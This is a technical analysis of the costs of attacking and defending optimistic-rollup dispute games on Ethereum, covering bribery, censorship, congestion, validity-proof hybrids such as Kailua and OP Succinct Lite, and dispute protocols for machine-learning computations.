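The game has T rounds, one for each block in the challenge period. The defender has a budget D and has to win N rounds, one for each move it must get into a block. The adversary has a budget A. In each round, the defender offers the proposer a payment for including its move, and the adversary sees this offer before deciding how much to offer the proposer to leave it out. The higher offer wins, a tie goes to the adversary, and only the winner pays. Proposers care only about the current block, which is a reasonable assumption because another validator usually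 proposes the next one.

The adversary wins the game once it has won T − N + 1 rounds, because the defender then has too few left. It can force this exactly when

A ≥ D × (T − N + 1)/N.

To see why, suppose first that A is smaller. The defender offers D/N in every round, which it can afford to pay N times. To stop the defender, the adversary would have to pay at least D/N in each of T − N + 1 rounds, which is more than it has.

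Now suppose A is at least this large. The adversary matches every offer up to D/N and lets higher offers through. The defender can't win N rounds, because it would have to pay more than D/N for each, which is more than D in total. The adversary therefore wins the T − N + 1 rounds it needs, and it can afford them because none costs more than D/N.

A seven-day period contains 50,400 blocks. If the defender needs 50 moves, the adversary must have

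(50,400 − 50 + 1)/50 ≈ 1,007

times the defender's budget. The defender has to pay for only 50 blocks, while the adversary has to pay for almost all the others.

The following table applies the formula to other periods and numbers of moves.

| Moves needed | Challenge period | Adversary's budget for each $1 of the defender's | Defender's budget against $10 billion |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1 hour | $300 | $33 million |
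| 1 | 1 day | $7,200 | $1.4 million |
| 1 | 7 days | $50,400 | $200,000 |
| 4 | 7 days | $12,599 | $790,000 |
| 50 | 5 days | $719 | $13.9 million |
| 50 | 7 days | $1,007 | $9.9 million |

The figures for a single move come from L2BEAT's *Cont*, a discussion post that preceded the five-day rule. It considers a contract with a short initial period in which the defender needs to make only one move, and that move extends the period to seven days. L2BEAT later used the same calculation to justify allowing one day for bribery. An adversary with $100 billion could block a move for a day only if the defender had less than about $14 million to offer.

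After the first move gets through, the defender still has to make the remaining moves. An adversary that has saved its $10 billion can spend it on censoring them, and the defender then needs closer to the $10 million in the last row. L2BEAT also notes that the adversary can pay to increase the number of moves the defender has to make.

Reducing the number of moves helps the defender a great deal. One reply to L2BEAT's earlier post suggests putting 4,095 intermediate hashes into each move, so that a player would need at most four moves. The adversary would then need about 12,600 times the defender's budget, up from 1,007 times.

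L2BEAT wants the defender's advantage to be much larger here than in the contest over bonds, because nobody refunds the payments to proposers. A defender that offers D/N in every round wins the game but may spend its whole budget. The adversary can cause this loss by appearing rich, without paying a bribe. The defender can reduce this risk by starting with ordinary fees and raising its offers only if its moves don't get through. Even if the defender loses a whole day this way, the adversary still needs 863 times the defender's remaining budget.

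Bribes may also work better when combined with other attacks. A commenter on L2BEAT's post describes an adversary that first tries to knock the defender's computer offline. If the defender still manages to send a move, the adversary tries to push it out of the mempool, where transactions wait for a block, while bribing proposers. The bribery game assumes that every offer reaches the proposer, so any time the defender loses to such attacks must be subtracted from T.

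### Proposers who rank transactions by fee

Some proposers don't compare bribes. Berger and colleagues cite an estimate that about 2% of proposers use Ethereum's default software, which fills the block with the transactions that pay the highest priority fee (a tip for the proposer) per unit of gas. To keep the defender's move out of such a block, the adversary must fill it with transactions that pay at least as much per unit as the defender's.

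Suppose the block holds G gas and the defender's move uses g. At a priority fee of f per unit, the defender would pay gf. The adversary has to buy at least G − g gas at the same rate, which costs (G − g)f. It must therefore outbid the defender by a factor of

k = (G − g)/g.

With the 30 million gas limit in the paper and 500,000 gas per BoLD move, k is about 60.

The exact result no longer has a simple formula, and the researchers suspect that none exists. They prove that only the number of fee-ranking proposers matters and not when their turns come. They also show that offering D/N every time remains close to optimal when the period contains many more blocks than the defender needs. If s of the T proposers rank by fee, the adversary's cheapest reply is to let N − 1 moves into those expensive blocks and to block all the rest. It then needs about

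A ≈ D × [(T − s) + k(s − N + 1)]/N.

The researchers model a one-week challenge period on Arbitrum with 50,000 blocks and a dispute of 60 moves. They assume that the adversary will spend up to $10 billion, roughly the value of all the assets it could steal. The defender needs about $12 million if every block proposer takes bribes, and $5.6 million if 1,000 of the proposers (2%) rank transactions by fee.

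The second figure is out of date because blocks have become larger. Çetin, writing for COINTURK NEWS in May 2026, gave a gas limit of about 60 million and reported that the Ethereum Foundation wants at least 200 million after the Glamsterdam upgrade. With the other assumptions unchanged, a limit of 60 million raises k to 119 and lowers the defender's budget to about $3.7 million. A limit of 200 million would raise k to 399 and lower the budget to about $1.4 million.

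The real gain from Glamsterdam will probably be smaller, because the upgrade also raises the gas needed to write new data to Ethereum, which every BoLD bisection does. If the gas for BoLD's moves rose as much as it did for Optimism's moves in the test that CoinGape reported, each move would use about 1.9 million gas. The factor k would then be only 103, and the defender would need about $4.1 million, slightly more than today. This estimate is rough, and the formula may need to change too, because Ethereum will meter gas for new data separately from other gas, according to The Block's *Ethereum devs schedule Glamsterdam upgrade for Hoodi testnet on Dec. 15* (2026).

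Berger and colleagues also don't consider several disputes at once. In BoLD, the adversary can post ten false claims and concentrate its bribes on one. A defender that divides its money equally can spend only a tenth of it on each dispute, so its advantage falls from about 1,000 to about 100. The defender could do better by moving money to the dispute under attack, but how much better is an open question.

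### Inclusion lists

Bribery would be much more expensive if any one of several proposers could include the defender's move in a block. Berger and colleagues model this with m proposers per round. The defender offers a fixed sum, shared among all who include the move, and the adversary offers a separate bribe to each proposer who leaves it out.

The adversary wins with certainty if it has m times as much as in the game with one proposer. The defender wins with very high probability if the adversary has less than

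D × m × (T − 4N + 1)/N.

For T = 50,000 and N = 60, the two thresholds differ by less than 1%. With 20 proposers, the defender's budget falls from $12 million to about $600,000. The defender could also get the same guarantee by promising a large payment only if exactly one proposer includes its move.

*EIP-7805*, by Thiery, d'Amato and colleagues, proposes fork-choice enforced inclusion lists (FOCIL), which would bring a version of this to Ethereum. Each member of a committee would list transactions waiting in the mempool, and validators would check whether the next block includes them. The Ethereum Foundation's *focil-devnet-0 spec*, for a test network planned for August 2026, has 16 members in each committee. If the attacker had to bribe all 16, the defender's $12 million would fall to about $750,000.

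However, FOCIL might not achieve the full factor of 16. Berger and colleagues note that a builder may ignore the lists if it has already filled the block with its own transactions, although rising fees make this hard to sustain. L2BEAT points out that proposers may be willing to produce no block. The adversary would then be back to bribing just one proposer, but would also have to cover the income that proposer loses by skipping its turn.

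FOCIL has also lost its place in Ethereum's upgrade schedule. In January 2026, the Ethereum Foundation's *Checkpoint 8* (2026) reported that developers had moved it out of Glamsterdam and were considering it for the following upgrade, Hegotá. *Ethereum Is Getting a Censorship Shield with EIP-7805* (Peaster, 2026) reported that they made it one of Hegotá's main features in February. On 3 December, they agreed to drop it from Hegotá to concentrate on protection against quantum computers, according to *Ethereum Core Devs Drop FOCIL from Hegotá Fork* (Basis Desk, 2026), an AI-written summary of a report by the news site Unchained. All six teams that develop Ethereum's execution software supported this, and FOCIL's champions led the withdrawal. The developers still had to ratify the decision the following week.

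### Filling the blocks

An adversary that wants to delay the defender by congesting Ethereum has to pay the base fee on every transaction, on top of any tip. The protocol destroys the base fee, so even an adversary that proposes its own blocks can't get it back. The base fee rises by 12.5% after each full block, so it doubles after about six full blocks in a row.

Suppose the base fee starts at 1 gwei and a block holds 60 million gas. Filling every block for ten minutes costs about 170 ETH and raises the fee to about 360 gwei. Another ten minutes brings the total to about 63,000 ETH. Congestion alone therefore can't keep a defender's moves off the chain for a week. It can make a few moves more expensive, but a move that uses 500,000 gas costs only 0.18 ETH at 360 gwei, and the defender can wait for the fee to fall.

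Berger and colleagues don't include the base fee in their game. The base fee makes long attacks on fee-ranking proposers harder than their formula implies, because the adversary has to fill those proposers' blocks completely. Berger and colleagues leave open whether an adversary could gain by combining bribes with attempts to raise the base fee.

A dispute with many false claims can also congest Ethereum by itself. In Shoup's example with a bond of 3 ETH, answering the million false claims would take up to 26 million bisections, or 13 trillion gas. At 60 million gas per block, the defender's moves alone would fill every block for about a month, far longer than BoLD allows. A bond of 2,000 ETH limits the attacker to 1,500 false claims, and the defender's bisections then fit into 325 full blocks, or about 65 minutes. Large bonds therefore also protect the defender's access to Ethereum against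 a "proof of whale" attack.

The adversary can still force the defender to reply in waves by bisecting all 1,500 false claims at once. Each wave of replies fills 12.5 blocks, and sending them all immediately would raise the base fee more than fourfold. If the defender spreads each wave over an hour to keep the fee down, 26 waves use up more than a day of its time.

Higher fees also reduce the resource ratio. If the gas price in Shoup's example stayed at 500 gwei throughout the dispute instead of 100, the defender would need about 11,750 ETH instead of 3,950, and the ratio would fall from about 750 to 255. The adversary would also pay more for gas on its own moves, but this would add little to the bonds it loses.

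### Fee attacks on the rollup itself

Flooding a rollup with transactions is much cheaper than flooding Ethereum. *Unaligned Incentives* (Chaliasos, Swann and colleagues, 2025) measures two such attacks, which affect how a rollup processes transactions and don't involve a dispute game.

One attack uses up the space for a rollup's data. Rollups publish their transactions on Ethereum in large packets called blobs, which have their own fee, and each batch of transactions can use only a few blobs. The adversary fills them by submitting transactions that need almost no computation but contain random data, which doesn't compress. Filling a blob takes about 5.1 million units of the rollup's own gas, which is cheap. The rollup's computing load stays low, so its gas price doesn't rise to stop the attack.

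On most of the rollups in the study, the attack could shut out other users for up to 30 minutes for less than 2 ETH. On three, it could continue indefinitely for about 0.8 to 2.7 ETH an hour. In another version, the adversary forces the rollup to publish many batches, which delays their finality 1.45 to 2.73 times as long as filling Ethereum's blobs directly.

The attack's low cost depends on low blob fees. With a starting blob fee of a billionth of a gwei, the 30-minute attack lasts about 150 Ethereum blocks before it becomes too expensive. If the fee started at 0.1 gwei, the adversary would have to stop after 25 blocks. Chaliasos and colleagues found Arbitrum much harder to shut down, because it mostly processes transactions in order of arrival and quickly raises its gas price when computation exceeds a set rate.

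These attacks can delay users and the data on which later claims depend. They don't stop a defender from playing a dispute that has already started, because its moves go directly to Ethereum and don't need space in the rollup's batches. However, if a dispute game put thousands of hashes into a blob to save moves, its defender would need fewer blocks but would have to compete for blobs.

The other attack targets rollups that prove every batch with a validity proof. Some operations use little gas but take a great deal of computation to prove, and a transaction made up of them can keep the machines that produce the proofs busy for hours. In the researchers' test, the attack delayed finality by more than eight hours, about 94 times the normal delay. The researchers reported both attacks to the rollup teams before publication, and every team adopted at least one countermeasure. A similar attack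 would be possible in a dispute game if the defender had to produce a validity proof for a computation that the adversary had deliberately made hard to prove.

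## Using validity proofs to cap the defender's cost

A defender who fights false claims one at a time spends more with each additional claim. A validity proof of the whole disputed computation refutes them all at once, because once the contract has verified the correct result, any conflicting claim must be false. The cost of this proof depends on the length of the computation, not on the number of false claims, so it caps what the defender has to spend.

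### When a full proof becomes cheaper

In April 2025, Shoup calculated such a ceiling for Arbitrum One, which posts a claim every hour covering fewer than 15,000 blocks. Proving an Ethereum block cost $0.088 on average at the time. An Arbitrum block contains about one-ninth as much gas, so proving an hour's blocks would cost about $150, or 0.075 ETH at his exchange rate of $2,000. But Arbitrum also runs a type of program that fits much more computation into each unit of gas, so Shoup multiplied the cost by ten to be safe. Checking the proof on Ethereum adds 0.03 ETH, bringing the total to just under 0.8 ETH.

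Fighting one false claim in a separate match costs 0.08 ETH. Ten matches therefore cost as much as a full proof, and a defender who faces ten or more false claims should stop playing and post the proof. Ten forfeited bonds then have to cover nine matches and the proof:

10 × bond ≥ 9 × 0.08 + 0.8 = 1.52 ETH.

Shoup sets the bond at 0.16 ETH. The defender spends at most 0.8 ETH on matches and 0.8 ETH on the proof, so it needs less than 1.8 ETH, including its own bond, however many false claims it faces. Under the square-root rule, with the same cheap matches, it would need about 1,000 ETH against an adversary with 3 million ETH.

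Shoup also describes a simpler variant without matches, in which any challenge leads directly to a proof of the whole claim. One forfeited bond must then cover the cost of the proof, so the bond has to be at least 0.8 ETH.

Both variants cost almost nothing while nobody disputes a claim. Keeping 0.16 ETH locked up costs about $16 a year at 5% interest, whereas proving every hour of Arbitrum One could cost up to $14 million a year.

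However, the ceiling applies to each hourly claim separately. An adversary that posts exactly ten false claims forfeits 1.6 ETH and makes the defender spend 1.52 ETH, a resource ratio barely above 1. If it did this to all 168 hourly claims in a week, the defender would need about 255 ETH, or $510,000, before any refunds.

### Proving costs since April 2025

*Best of Both Worlds?* (Coutinho and Teixeira, 2025) gives an average price of about $0.06 per Ethereum block for September 2025, with individual provers ranging from $0.02 to $0.21. The table below applies these prices to Shoup's calculation and keeps his other assumptions.

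| Price of proving an Ethereum block | Proving and checking one hour of Arbitrum One | False claims that justify a full proof |
|---|---|---|
| $0.088 (average, April 2025) | 0.78 ETH | 10 |
| $0.06 (average, September 2025) | 0.54 ETH | 7 |
| $0.02 (SP1 Hypercube) | 0.20 ETH | 3 |
| $0.21 (R0VM) | 1.82 ETH | 23 |

The cheapest prover, SP1 Hypercube, did not meet the usual security target of 128 bits, so its lower price partly reflects lower security.

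Coutinho and Teixeira assume that proving a rollup block with 5 million gas costs $0.33. Per unit of gas, this is about 12% more than Shoup's price after he multiplies it by ten as a safety margin, so the increased price may only be realistic, not conservative. Prices have probably fallen since. Celo, a rollup that uses validity proofs in its disputes, switched to SP1 Hypercube in May 2026 and expected its proving costs to drop by more than 60%.

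The switching point also depends on Ethereum's gas price, because gas makes up nearly all the cost of a match. Shoup assumes 100 gwei. At 10 gwei, a match costs 0.008 ETH, and a full proof at his April 2025 price saves money only if there are at least about 94 false claims.

### Kailua: proving that a claim is false

Kailua, designed by the proof-software company RISC Zero, skips bisection. A proposer publishes hashes of intermediate states along with the final one. RISC Zero's *Kailua* gives the example of a 64-block claim with a hash after every eighth block. If a second proposer posts a conflicting claim, anyone can compare the two lists, find the first hash on which they differ, and prove the correct hash for the eight blocks ending there. The proof eliminates one or both claims, and neither can become final until the proof is submitted.

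A proposer puts up one bond for all its claims. According to L2BEAT, a single proof against any of them removes the proposer and all its later claims, and the bond goes to an address the prover chooses. RISC Zero recommends a bond that covers the cost of the proof plus a generous tip. It estimates that proving a single OP Mainnet block costs $100 in the worst case.

An adversary with many accounts can post many false claims, and each may need its own proof. But the defender can instead prove its own claim correct from beginning to end, which eliminates all rival claims at once. Kailua therefore has the same kind of cap on the defender's cost as Shoup's hybrid.

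Conflicting claims must arrive within the challenge period, but the proofs have no deadline. If the defender runs out of proving capacity, the dispute stays open and delays withdrawals, but the contract doesn't accept a false claim.

### OP Succinct Lite: proving that a claim is true

In OP Succinct Lite, by the proof-software company Succinct, a challenger puts up a bond but doesn't have to prove anything. Succinct's *Architecture* explains that the challenge starts a deadline for proving the original claim. Whoever supplies that proof in time receives the challenger's bond. If nobody does, the challenger wins and receives the proposer's bond. As an example, Li's *Introducing OP Succinct Lite* suggests 12 hours for challenges and 24 hours for the proof.

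The adversary can't prove a false claim, so under these rules the defender needs only a challenge bond to defeat each one, and it gets the bond back after winning. The adversary also gains little by challenging its own false claims, since the defender hasn't yet done any expensive work.

The cost comes from defending true claims. If the adversary challenges one, somebody has to prove the entire claim before the deadline. Each claim can be challenged only once, so extra identities don't make that claim more expensive to defend. But the adversary can challenge several successive claims, and each needs its own proof. A true claim that isn't proved in time loses, along with every claim built on it. Overloading the provers can therefore defeat true claims in OP Succinct Lite, whereas in Kailua it only delays them.

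### Which chains use them

Celo became the first chain to run OP Succinct Lite on its main network, on 10 December 2025 according to its *Jello Hardfork*. Optimism has since specified its own version of the design, which is open to everyone, in *ZK Dispute Game*, although its *Fault proofs* still presented bisection as the standard method in July 2026. Base has also specified contracts in which challengers use proofs about intermediate states.

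Kailua's best-known user was BOB, a rollup with about $75 million in assets. BOB stopped using it on 16 September 2026, when its Guardian returned withdrawals to a permissioned bisection game. L2BEAT's *BOB* describes that game as non-functional because its program is too old to process the chain's current blocks. BOB's security now depends entirely on its approved operators. In September 2025, Coutinho and Teixeira also named Eclipse, SOON and MegaETH among the projects that had embraced disputes settled by a single proof, but such plans can change, as BOB's did.

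### Proving capacity as a target

Coutinho and Teixeira's article is the most detailed critique of these designs. Cartesi, which develops the competing Dave protocol, funded it. Coutinho and Teixeira accept that one honest validator is enough to keep false claims from winning, but argue that one is not enough to keep the chain moving.

Its main example is BOB with Kailua. Each claim covers 12 hours, or 21,600 blocks, divided into 3,600 slices of six blocks. An adversary posts 3,600 false claims, each with an error in a different slice, so the defender has to prove the whole 12 hours. With a challenge period of one week, 14 such disputes can be open at once. At $0.33 per block, the defender needs about $100,000 before it receives any rewards.

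A defender with a hundredth of the necessary computing power would slow the chain to a hundredth of its normal speed. Proving a week's 302,400 blocks one after another, at 3.5 minutes each, would take two years. (The article says one year, but its own figures give 735 days.)

The defender's cost also grows with the rollup's throughput. Coutinho and Teixeira calculate that if BOB processed 400 times as much, a week's defence would cost about $40 million, and proving would have to become 99.75% cheaper to offset the increase. In Dave, the defender's work in a dispute grows only with the logarithm of the throughput.

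Kailua's designers answer that defenders don't have to own the machines. Boundless' *Introducing OP Kailua* describes how validators can challenge first and buy the proof afterwards on a market for proving services. Shoup and a commenter on his article point out that different provers can also work on different blocks and combine the results. Coutinho and Teixeira reply that the defender would have to trust these services and still pay them in advance.

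RISC Zero also argues that Sybils have to prove each other's faults at no added cost to the defender. This works well against an adversary that wants one of its false claims accepted, but one that only wants delay can leave its claims unproven and make the defender wait or pay.

But the attack on BOB would also tie up 25,200 ETH, because each of the 50,400 false claims would come from a different account with a bond of 0.5 ETH. At Shoup's exchange rate, that is about $50 million, or 500 times the defender's proving costs. The adversary can afford to repeat the attack only if it gets most of this money back.

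### Recovering the loser's bond

In Kailua, the adversary can recover a bond by refuting its own claim. If the contract paid whoever submitted a proof first, the adversary could copy the defender's proof and get it into a block earlier. Writing the recipient's address into the proof prevents this. However, the adversary can still prepare its own proof before it posts the false claim, then submit it as soon as it sees the defender's proof pending, which leaves the defender unpaid for its work.

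The adversary can make the defender's proof cost more than its own by putting the first error in a slice that is hard to prove and a second error in an easy one. Coutinho and Teixeira therefore recommend paying only for a proof of the first error, which makes both sides' costs equal at best. Sharing the bond among everyone who submits a valid proof doesn't help, because an adversary that submits k valid proofs against one honest proof recovers k/(k + 1) of its bond.

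They consider burning half of the bond the best remedy. The adversary then loses at least the burned half, and the resource ratio is

bond / (2 × cost of one proof).

For BOB, proving a slice of six blocks costs about $2, and the bond of 0.5 ETH is worth $1,000. If half the bond is burned, the attacker loses $500, which is about 250 times the defender's cost, or about 42 times if checking the proof costs another $10 in gas. At 400 times the throughput, proving a slice would cost about $800, and the same bond would give a ratio of only 0.6. A ratio of 100 would then require a bond of almost $160,000. (The article gives $26,000, which corresponds to slices of one block instead of six.) Burning half the bond would thus protect a rollup of BOB's size quite well, but not a much larger one unless proving becomes cheaper.

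Honest provers can also waste money by competing. If ten of them prove the same error, nine go unpaid. The article suggests letting each prover take part at random, but by its calculation the waste would still grow with the number of provers. That calculation multiplies the cost of a proof by the probability of taking part, but not the reward. If the reward is multiplied by that probability too, the expected number of proofs stays close to the reward divided by the cost of a proof, however many provers there are. The provers' expected profits are close to zero under either calculation, so the doubts raised in the article about their motivation remain.

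Another remedy is to let a prover reserve the reward before starting work. Gonzalez, Shishkin and Diamond (2026), in *Auditing Report*, examined such a feature in Kailua. A prover pays a deposit for a temporary permit. When somebody proves the claim false, the prover holding the first permit at that time receives the proposer's bond, even if someone else submitted the proof. The auditors found that an attacker could spot a proof on its way to Ethereum and buy a permit just ahead of it. Kailua's developers responded with a delay before permits take effect.

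The delay protects proofs already on their way, but an adversary could apparently still post a false claim and immediately buy the first permit on it. An honest prover would then have to work unpaid or wait for the permit to expire. Gonzalez and colleagues acknowledge that it is hard to guarantee provers their full reward while anyone can submit a proof.

### When an interactive game is still better

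Coutinho and Teixeira conclude that Dave is better under attack, that a rollup that needs fast withdrawals should prove everything, and that designs like Kailua are never the best choice. Their case for Dave is strongest when a full proof would be very expensive, because Dave's defender proves at most one coarse step per match. But their figures are for Dave's faster variant, whose delays are conjectured. A single false claim can prolong a Dave dispute by days, while a defender with enough proving capacity can settle a Kailua dispute within hours.

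Shoup's hybrid lets the defender fight false claims interactively when there are few and pay for a full proof only when there are many. *SI-RVP* (2026) instead proposes moving the bisection off Ethereum and proving only the last instruction. This keeps the proof small, but the players still have to narrow the dispute to that instruction first.

### Why a challenge period remains

Unless a rollup proves every claim, its contract still accepts unchallenged claims by default, so the defender needs enough time to get at least one move past a censor. Coutinho and Teixeira therefore keep the usual one-week window. RISC Zero's *why kailua unlocks fast finality* argues that an hour could be enough, because only a dishonest majority on Ethereum could censor for a week, and such a majority could do far worse than block disputes.

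This argument understates the risk to rollups, which a dishonest majority could empty just by blocking challenges. A one-hour period would also be weaker against bribery. Even if the defender had to get only one move through, outbidding the same adversary would cost 168 times as much as it would over a week.

RISC Zero argues for one-hour withdrawals, but its documentation tells operators to keep their existing challenge period. According to the documentation, the current version lacks a feature advertised earlier in the same text, which would automatically lengthen the challenge period when Ethereum is congested.

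An adversary can exploit two deadlines in OP Succinct Lite. With Li's example settings, blocking challenges for 12 hours gets a false claim accepted, and blocking the proof for 24 hours defeats a true one. Li offers a choice between one-day and seven-day finality.

### What a bug in the proof system would do

If a bug let an adversary prove something false, a dispute game would enforce the wrong result. In Optimism's design, a valid proof always wins, so a forged one could let the adversary withdraw other people's money. In Kailua, a forged proof could also eliminate the true claim. The final safeguard is a delay, one day for a Kailua deployment according to L2BEAT, during which the Guardian can reject the result. Anyone who can demonstrate an exploit can also halt RISC Zero's verifier, the contract that checks the proofs, but disputes then stay open until someone supplies a working verifier.

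A rollup could require proofs from several independent systems, but according to Coutinho and Teixeira this at least doubles the cost of proving. Shoup suggests a security council as a backstop. This fits a dispute game, which already includes a waiting period. A rollup without a waiting period would have to wait seven days anyway, because the council would need time to act and an adversary could censor its transactions too.

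The opposite failure occurs when nobody can prove a true claim. Each proof has limits on memory and computation, and Optimism's specification warns that an adversary could fill blocks with transactions that take a lot of either to prove. If somebody then challenged a true claim, that claim would lose, as would every claim built on it, unless the Guardian intervened. Chaliasos and colleagues demonstrated that a similar attack causes delays on rollups that prove every batch.

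A proof can also be valid when the program it covers contains a mistake. In December 2025, BOB had to update its proof system because of a bug in Kona, the software that reconstructs the rollup's blocks from data on Ethereum. Somebody also had to resolve one claim manually. Under the design described in Optimism's *ZK Fault Proof VM*, every such repair creates a new program identity, which governance has to put in place.

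Dave and single-level BoLD also depend on the proof system, since both use a validity proof for the last step. Three-level BoLD and the OP Stack's bisection game don't, because Ethereum executes the final instruction itself.

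## What a dispute over a machine learning computation costs

A rollup dispute ends with a tiny instruction that every computer carries out identically. Neural networks are harder to check. A network consists of thousands of operators, such as matrix multiplications, which act on large arrays of numbers called tensors. Many operators also use weights, the numbers a model learns during training. A forward pass runs an input through the whole network once. Training repeats such passes and adjusts the weights after each step.

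Even one operator can be too large for a contract to run. *opML* (Conway, So and colleagues, 2024) estimates that multiplying two 1,000 × 1,000 integer matrices on Ethereum would take more than 3 billion gas, enough to fill 50 blocks at a limit of 60 million gas each. The parties must therefore narrow the dispute to a smaller step within the operator or find a referee who can run the whole operator.

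### Why two honest runs can disagree

Graphics processors (GPUs) usually calculate with floating-point numbers, which keep only a limited number of digits. They round the result of each addition, so the order of the additions can change the total. With 32-bit numbers, (100,000,000 + 1) − 100,000,000 gives 0 because rounding removes the 1, while (100,000,000 − 100,000,000) + 1 gives 1. GPUs split long sums among many processors, and different models of GPU split them differently. Two honest parties can therefore post different hashes for the same computation, and a referee who accepts only one hash would penalise the other party for using different hardware.

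One remedy is to make the arithmetic identical on every machine. opML uses fixed-point numbers, at a small loss of accuracy, and software that handles floating-point numbers consistently across machines. *Verde* (Arun, St. Arnaud and colleagues, 2025) keeps ordinary floating-point numbers but forces every GPU to add them in the same order. Most of the Verde researchers work at Gensyn, a company that builds decentralised machine learning. Their library, RepOps, slows the computation down by the following amounts.

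| Model and task | T4 GPU | A100 GPU |
|---|---|---|
| DistilBERT (66 million weights), inference | 74% | 84% |
| DistilBERT, training | 258% | 312% |
| Llama (1 billion weights), inference | 218% | 58% |
| Llama (1 billion weights), training | 374% | 67% |
| Llama (8 billion weights), inference | not measured | 98% |
| Llama (8 billion weights), fine-tuning | not measured | 126% |

("Inference" means using a finished model, and "fine-tuning" means training it a little further.)

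Every run incurs this overhead, whether or not a dispute follows. Verde also needs at least two trainers to do the same job. For the smaller Llama model, two training runs with RepOps take about 3.3 times as much GPU time as one ordinary run on an A100, and about 9.5 times as much on a T4. The library supports only 32-bit numbers and a single GPU per trainer, so these figures don't cover large models trained on many GPUs at lower precision.

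*EigenAI* (2026) avoids rewriting the operators by fixing the GPU type, driver, software and random seed for each request. An honest rerun then gives exactly the same output, but only people with that hardware can check it.

### From a training run to one operator

Suppose two trainers each run 8,000 training steps on a Llama model with 8 billion weights and report different results. In Verde, each has saved 20 checkpoints, one every 400 steps. The referee can be the client who ordered the job.

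1. Both trainers send the referee the hashes of their checkpoints. The first pair that differs narrows the dispute to 400 steps.
2. Both rerun these 400 steps from the last agreed checkpoint and send a hash for every 20th step. They then rerun the 20 steps still in dispute and send a hash for each.
3. Both rerun the one remaining step and send a hash for every operator in it, including those that update the weights. The referee picks the first operator on which they differ.
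4. The trainers reveal their descriptions of this operator. If they disagree about which operator belongs there, the referee looks at the client's specification. If they disagree about an input, a Merkle proof or the agreed output of an earlier operator settles it. The referee has to run the operator only if the inputs match and the outputs don't.

Each trainer reruns 421 of the 8,000 steps, or 5.3%. With N checkpoints at each level, the share is

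1/N + 1/N² + 1/N³ + …,

so 100 checkpoints reduce it to about 1%. These shares are calculations, and Arun and colleagues report no timed dispute.

Saving more checkpoints reduces reruns but takes more storage. At four bytes per weight, 20 checkpoints take 640 GB and 100 take 3.2 TB. To restart from a checkpoint, a trainer also needs the state of the optimizer, the procedure that adjusts the weights. With the common Adam optimizer, this state is twice as large as the weights, which raises the totals to about 1.9 TB and 9.6 TB.

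One hash of this model's weights and optimizer state took about 15 seconds on a computer with an Apple M3 chip. At that rate, hashing 20 checkpoints would take five minutes, and hashing after each of the 8,000 steps would take 33 hours. The real commitments would take longer, because they also cover every operator's inputs and outputs during the step.

Until the last round, the hashes amount to only a few kilobytes per trainer. If the referee has to run the disputed operator, it also needs the operator's inputs. Arun and colleagues suggest splitting the largest operators into smaller ones that need dozens of megabytes of memory, and estimate that the referee needs about a hundredth of the resources required to run the model. A client with a laptop could manage that, but it would be hard for a contract on Ethereum, which has no built-in floating-point arithmetic. They leave a contract-based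 referee to future work.

### From one operator to one instruction

opML continues until a contract can make the final decision. The parties first bisect the series of operators, which they can run on GPUs as usual. Once a single operator remains, they switch to a version of it for a simple virtual machine and bisect its instructions. The contract then executes the last one. Multiplying two 1,000 × 1,000 matrices takes a billion multiplications, so this second phase would add about 30 rounds or more.

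Conway and colleagues expect GPUs and other parallel hardware to be tens or hundreds of times faster than the virtual machine. Splitting the dispute into two phases limits the slow execution to one operator. With n operators of m instructions each, the hash trees grow in proportion to m + n instead of m × n. The virtual machine can hold only 4 GB, and a LLaMA model with 7 billion weights takes up about 26 GB, so the machine loads data only as needed.

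When the dispute moves from one phase to the next, a validity proof has to show that the virtual machine starts from the state the parties agreed on. Conway and colleagues don't report what this proof costs. They ran the LLaMA model on an ordinary PC within 32 GB of memory, but give no measurements of a dispute.

*Towards Verifiable AI with Lightweight Cryptographic Proofs of Inference* (Anchuri, Campanelli and colleagues, 2026) ends the search at a single neuron, which is one number that the network calculates from earlier ones. Each party commits to a list of every neuron's output, each with a hash of all the outputs before it. Bisection finds the first neuron on which the lists differ, and the referee recalculates it from its inputs and weights. In the matrix example, the product has a million entries, so the search would take about 20 rounds instead of 30, but the referee would then do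 1,000 multiplications. The protocol assumes that at least one of the two parties is honest and that two honest parties would get exactly the same numbers.

### Accepting small differences

*TAO* (Yao, Su and colleagues, 2025) allows honest parties to get slightly different numbers. The team ran each model on several types of GPU with 50 sample inputs and measured how much each operator's output varied. They set the tolerances at three times the largest variation. The model's owner commits to these tolerances together with the weights and the list of operators.

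A proposer runs the model for a user and posts one hash that covers the model, input, output and hardware settings. Posting the hash uses about 226,000 gas. Anyone who reruns the model and gets an output that differs from the proposer's by more than the tolerances allow can challenge the result. In each round, the proposer divides the disputed operators into consecutive groups and posts hashes of the tensors entering and leaving each group. The challenger reruns the groups and picks the first whose output is outside the tolerances.

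Once the dispute has narrowed to one operator, the challenger can demand a proof that the error in the proposer's output is no larger than rounding could cause. For language models, this limit is 100 to 1,000 times looser than the measured tolerances. If the error falls between the two limits, a committee reruns the operator and decides by majority vote.

Yao and colleagues measured disputes in which each round cut the remaining operators in half.

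| Model | Operations in one forward pass | Rounds | Challenger's reruns, in forward passes | Gas |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| BERT-large (text) | 19 billion | 11 | 0.50–1.06 | 1.98 million |
| ResNet-152 (image recognition) | 23 billion | 11 | 0.51–1.05 | 1.98 million |
| Qwen3-8B (text) | 485 billion | 13 | 0.46–1.00 | 2.16 million |
| Stable Diffusion v1-5 (image generation) | 802 billion | 12 | 0.39–1.24 | 2.07 million |

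Each round takes roughly half as much computation as the one before, so the rounds together take close to one forward pass. This total excludes the full pass the challenger already ran to find the error, as well as the proposer's work. Dividing the operators into 12 groups instead of two reduces the number of rounds for BERT-large from about 11 to three.

Each extra round adds about 89,000 gas to a fixed cost of about 1 million. At a gas price of 1 gwei and $2,000 per ETH, the Qwen3-8B dispute costs about $4.30 in gas. Conway and colleagues cite a computing cost of $0.001 for 1,000 tokens of text from GPT-3.5, so the gas can cost thousands of times as much as the answer in dispute.

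The Qwen3-8B figures are for predicting a single token. For an answer of 1,000 tokens, the parties would first need about ten more rounds to find the disputed token. Yao and colleagues describe this extension but did not measure it.

They also give no figure for the data the parties exchange. Hashes show only whether two tensors are identical, so the challenger needs the proposer's actual numbers to tell whether a difference is within the tolerance.

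One possible error with a tolerance is that an honest proposer can exceed it, for example by using a new GPU that wasn't part of the calibration. Tests produced no false alarms in 1,000 honest runs, so the true rate could still be as high as about 0.3%.

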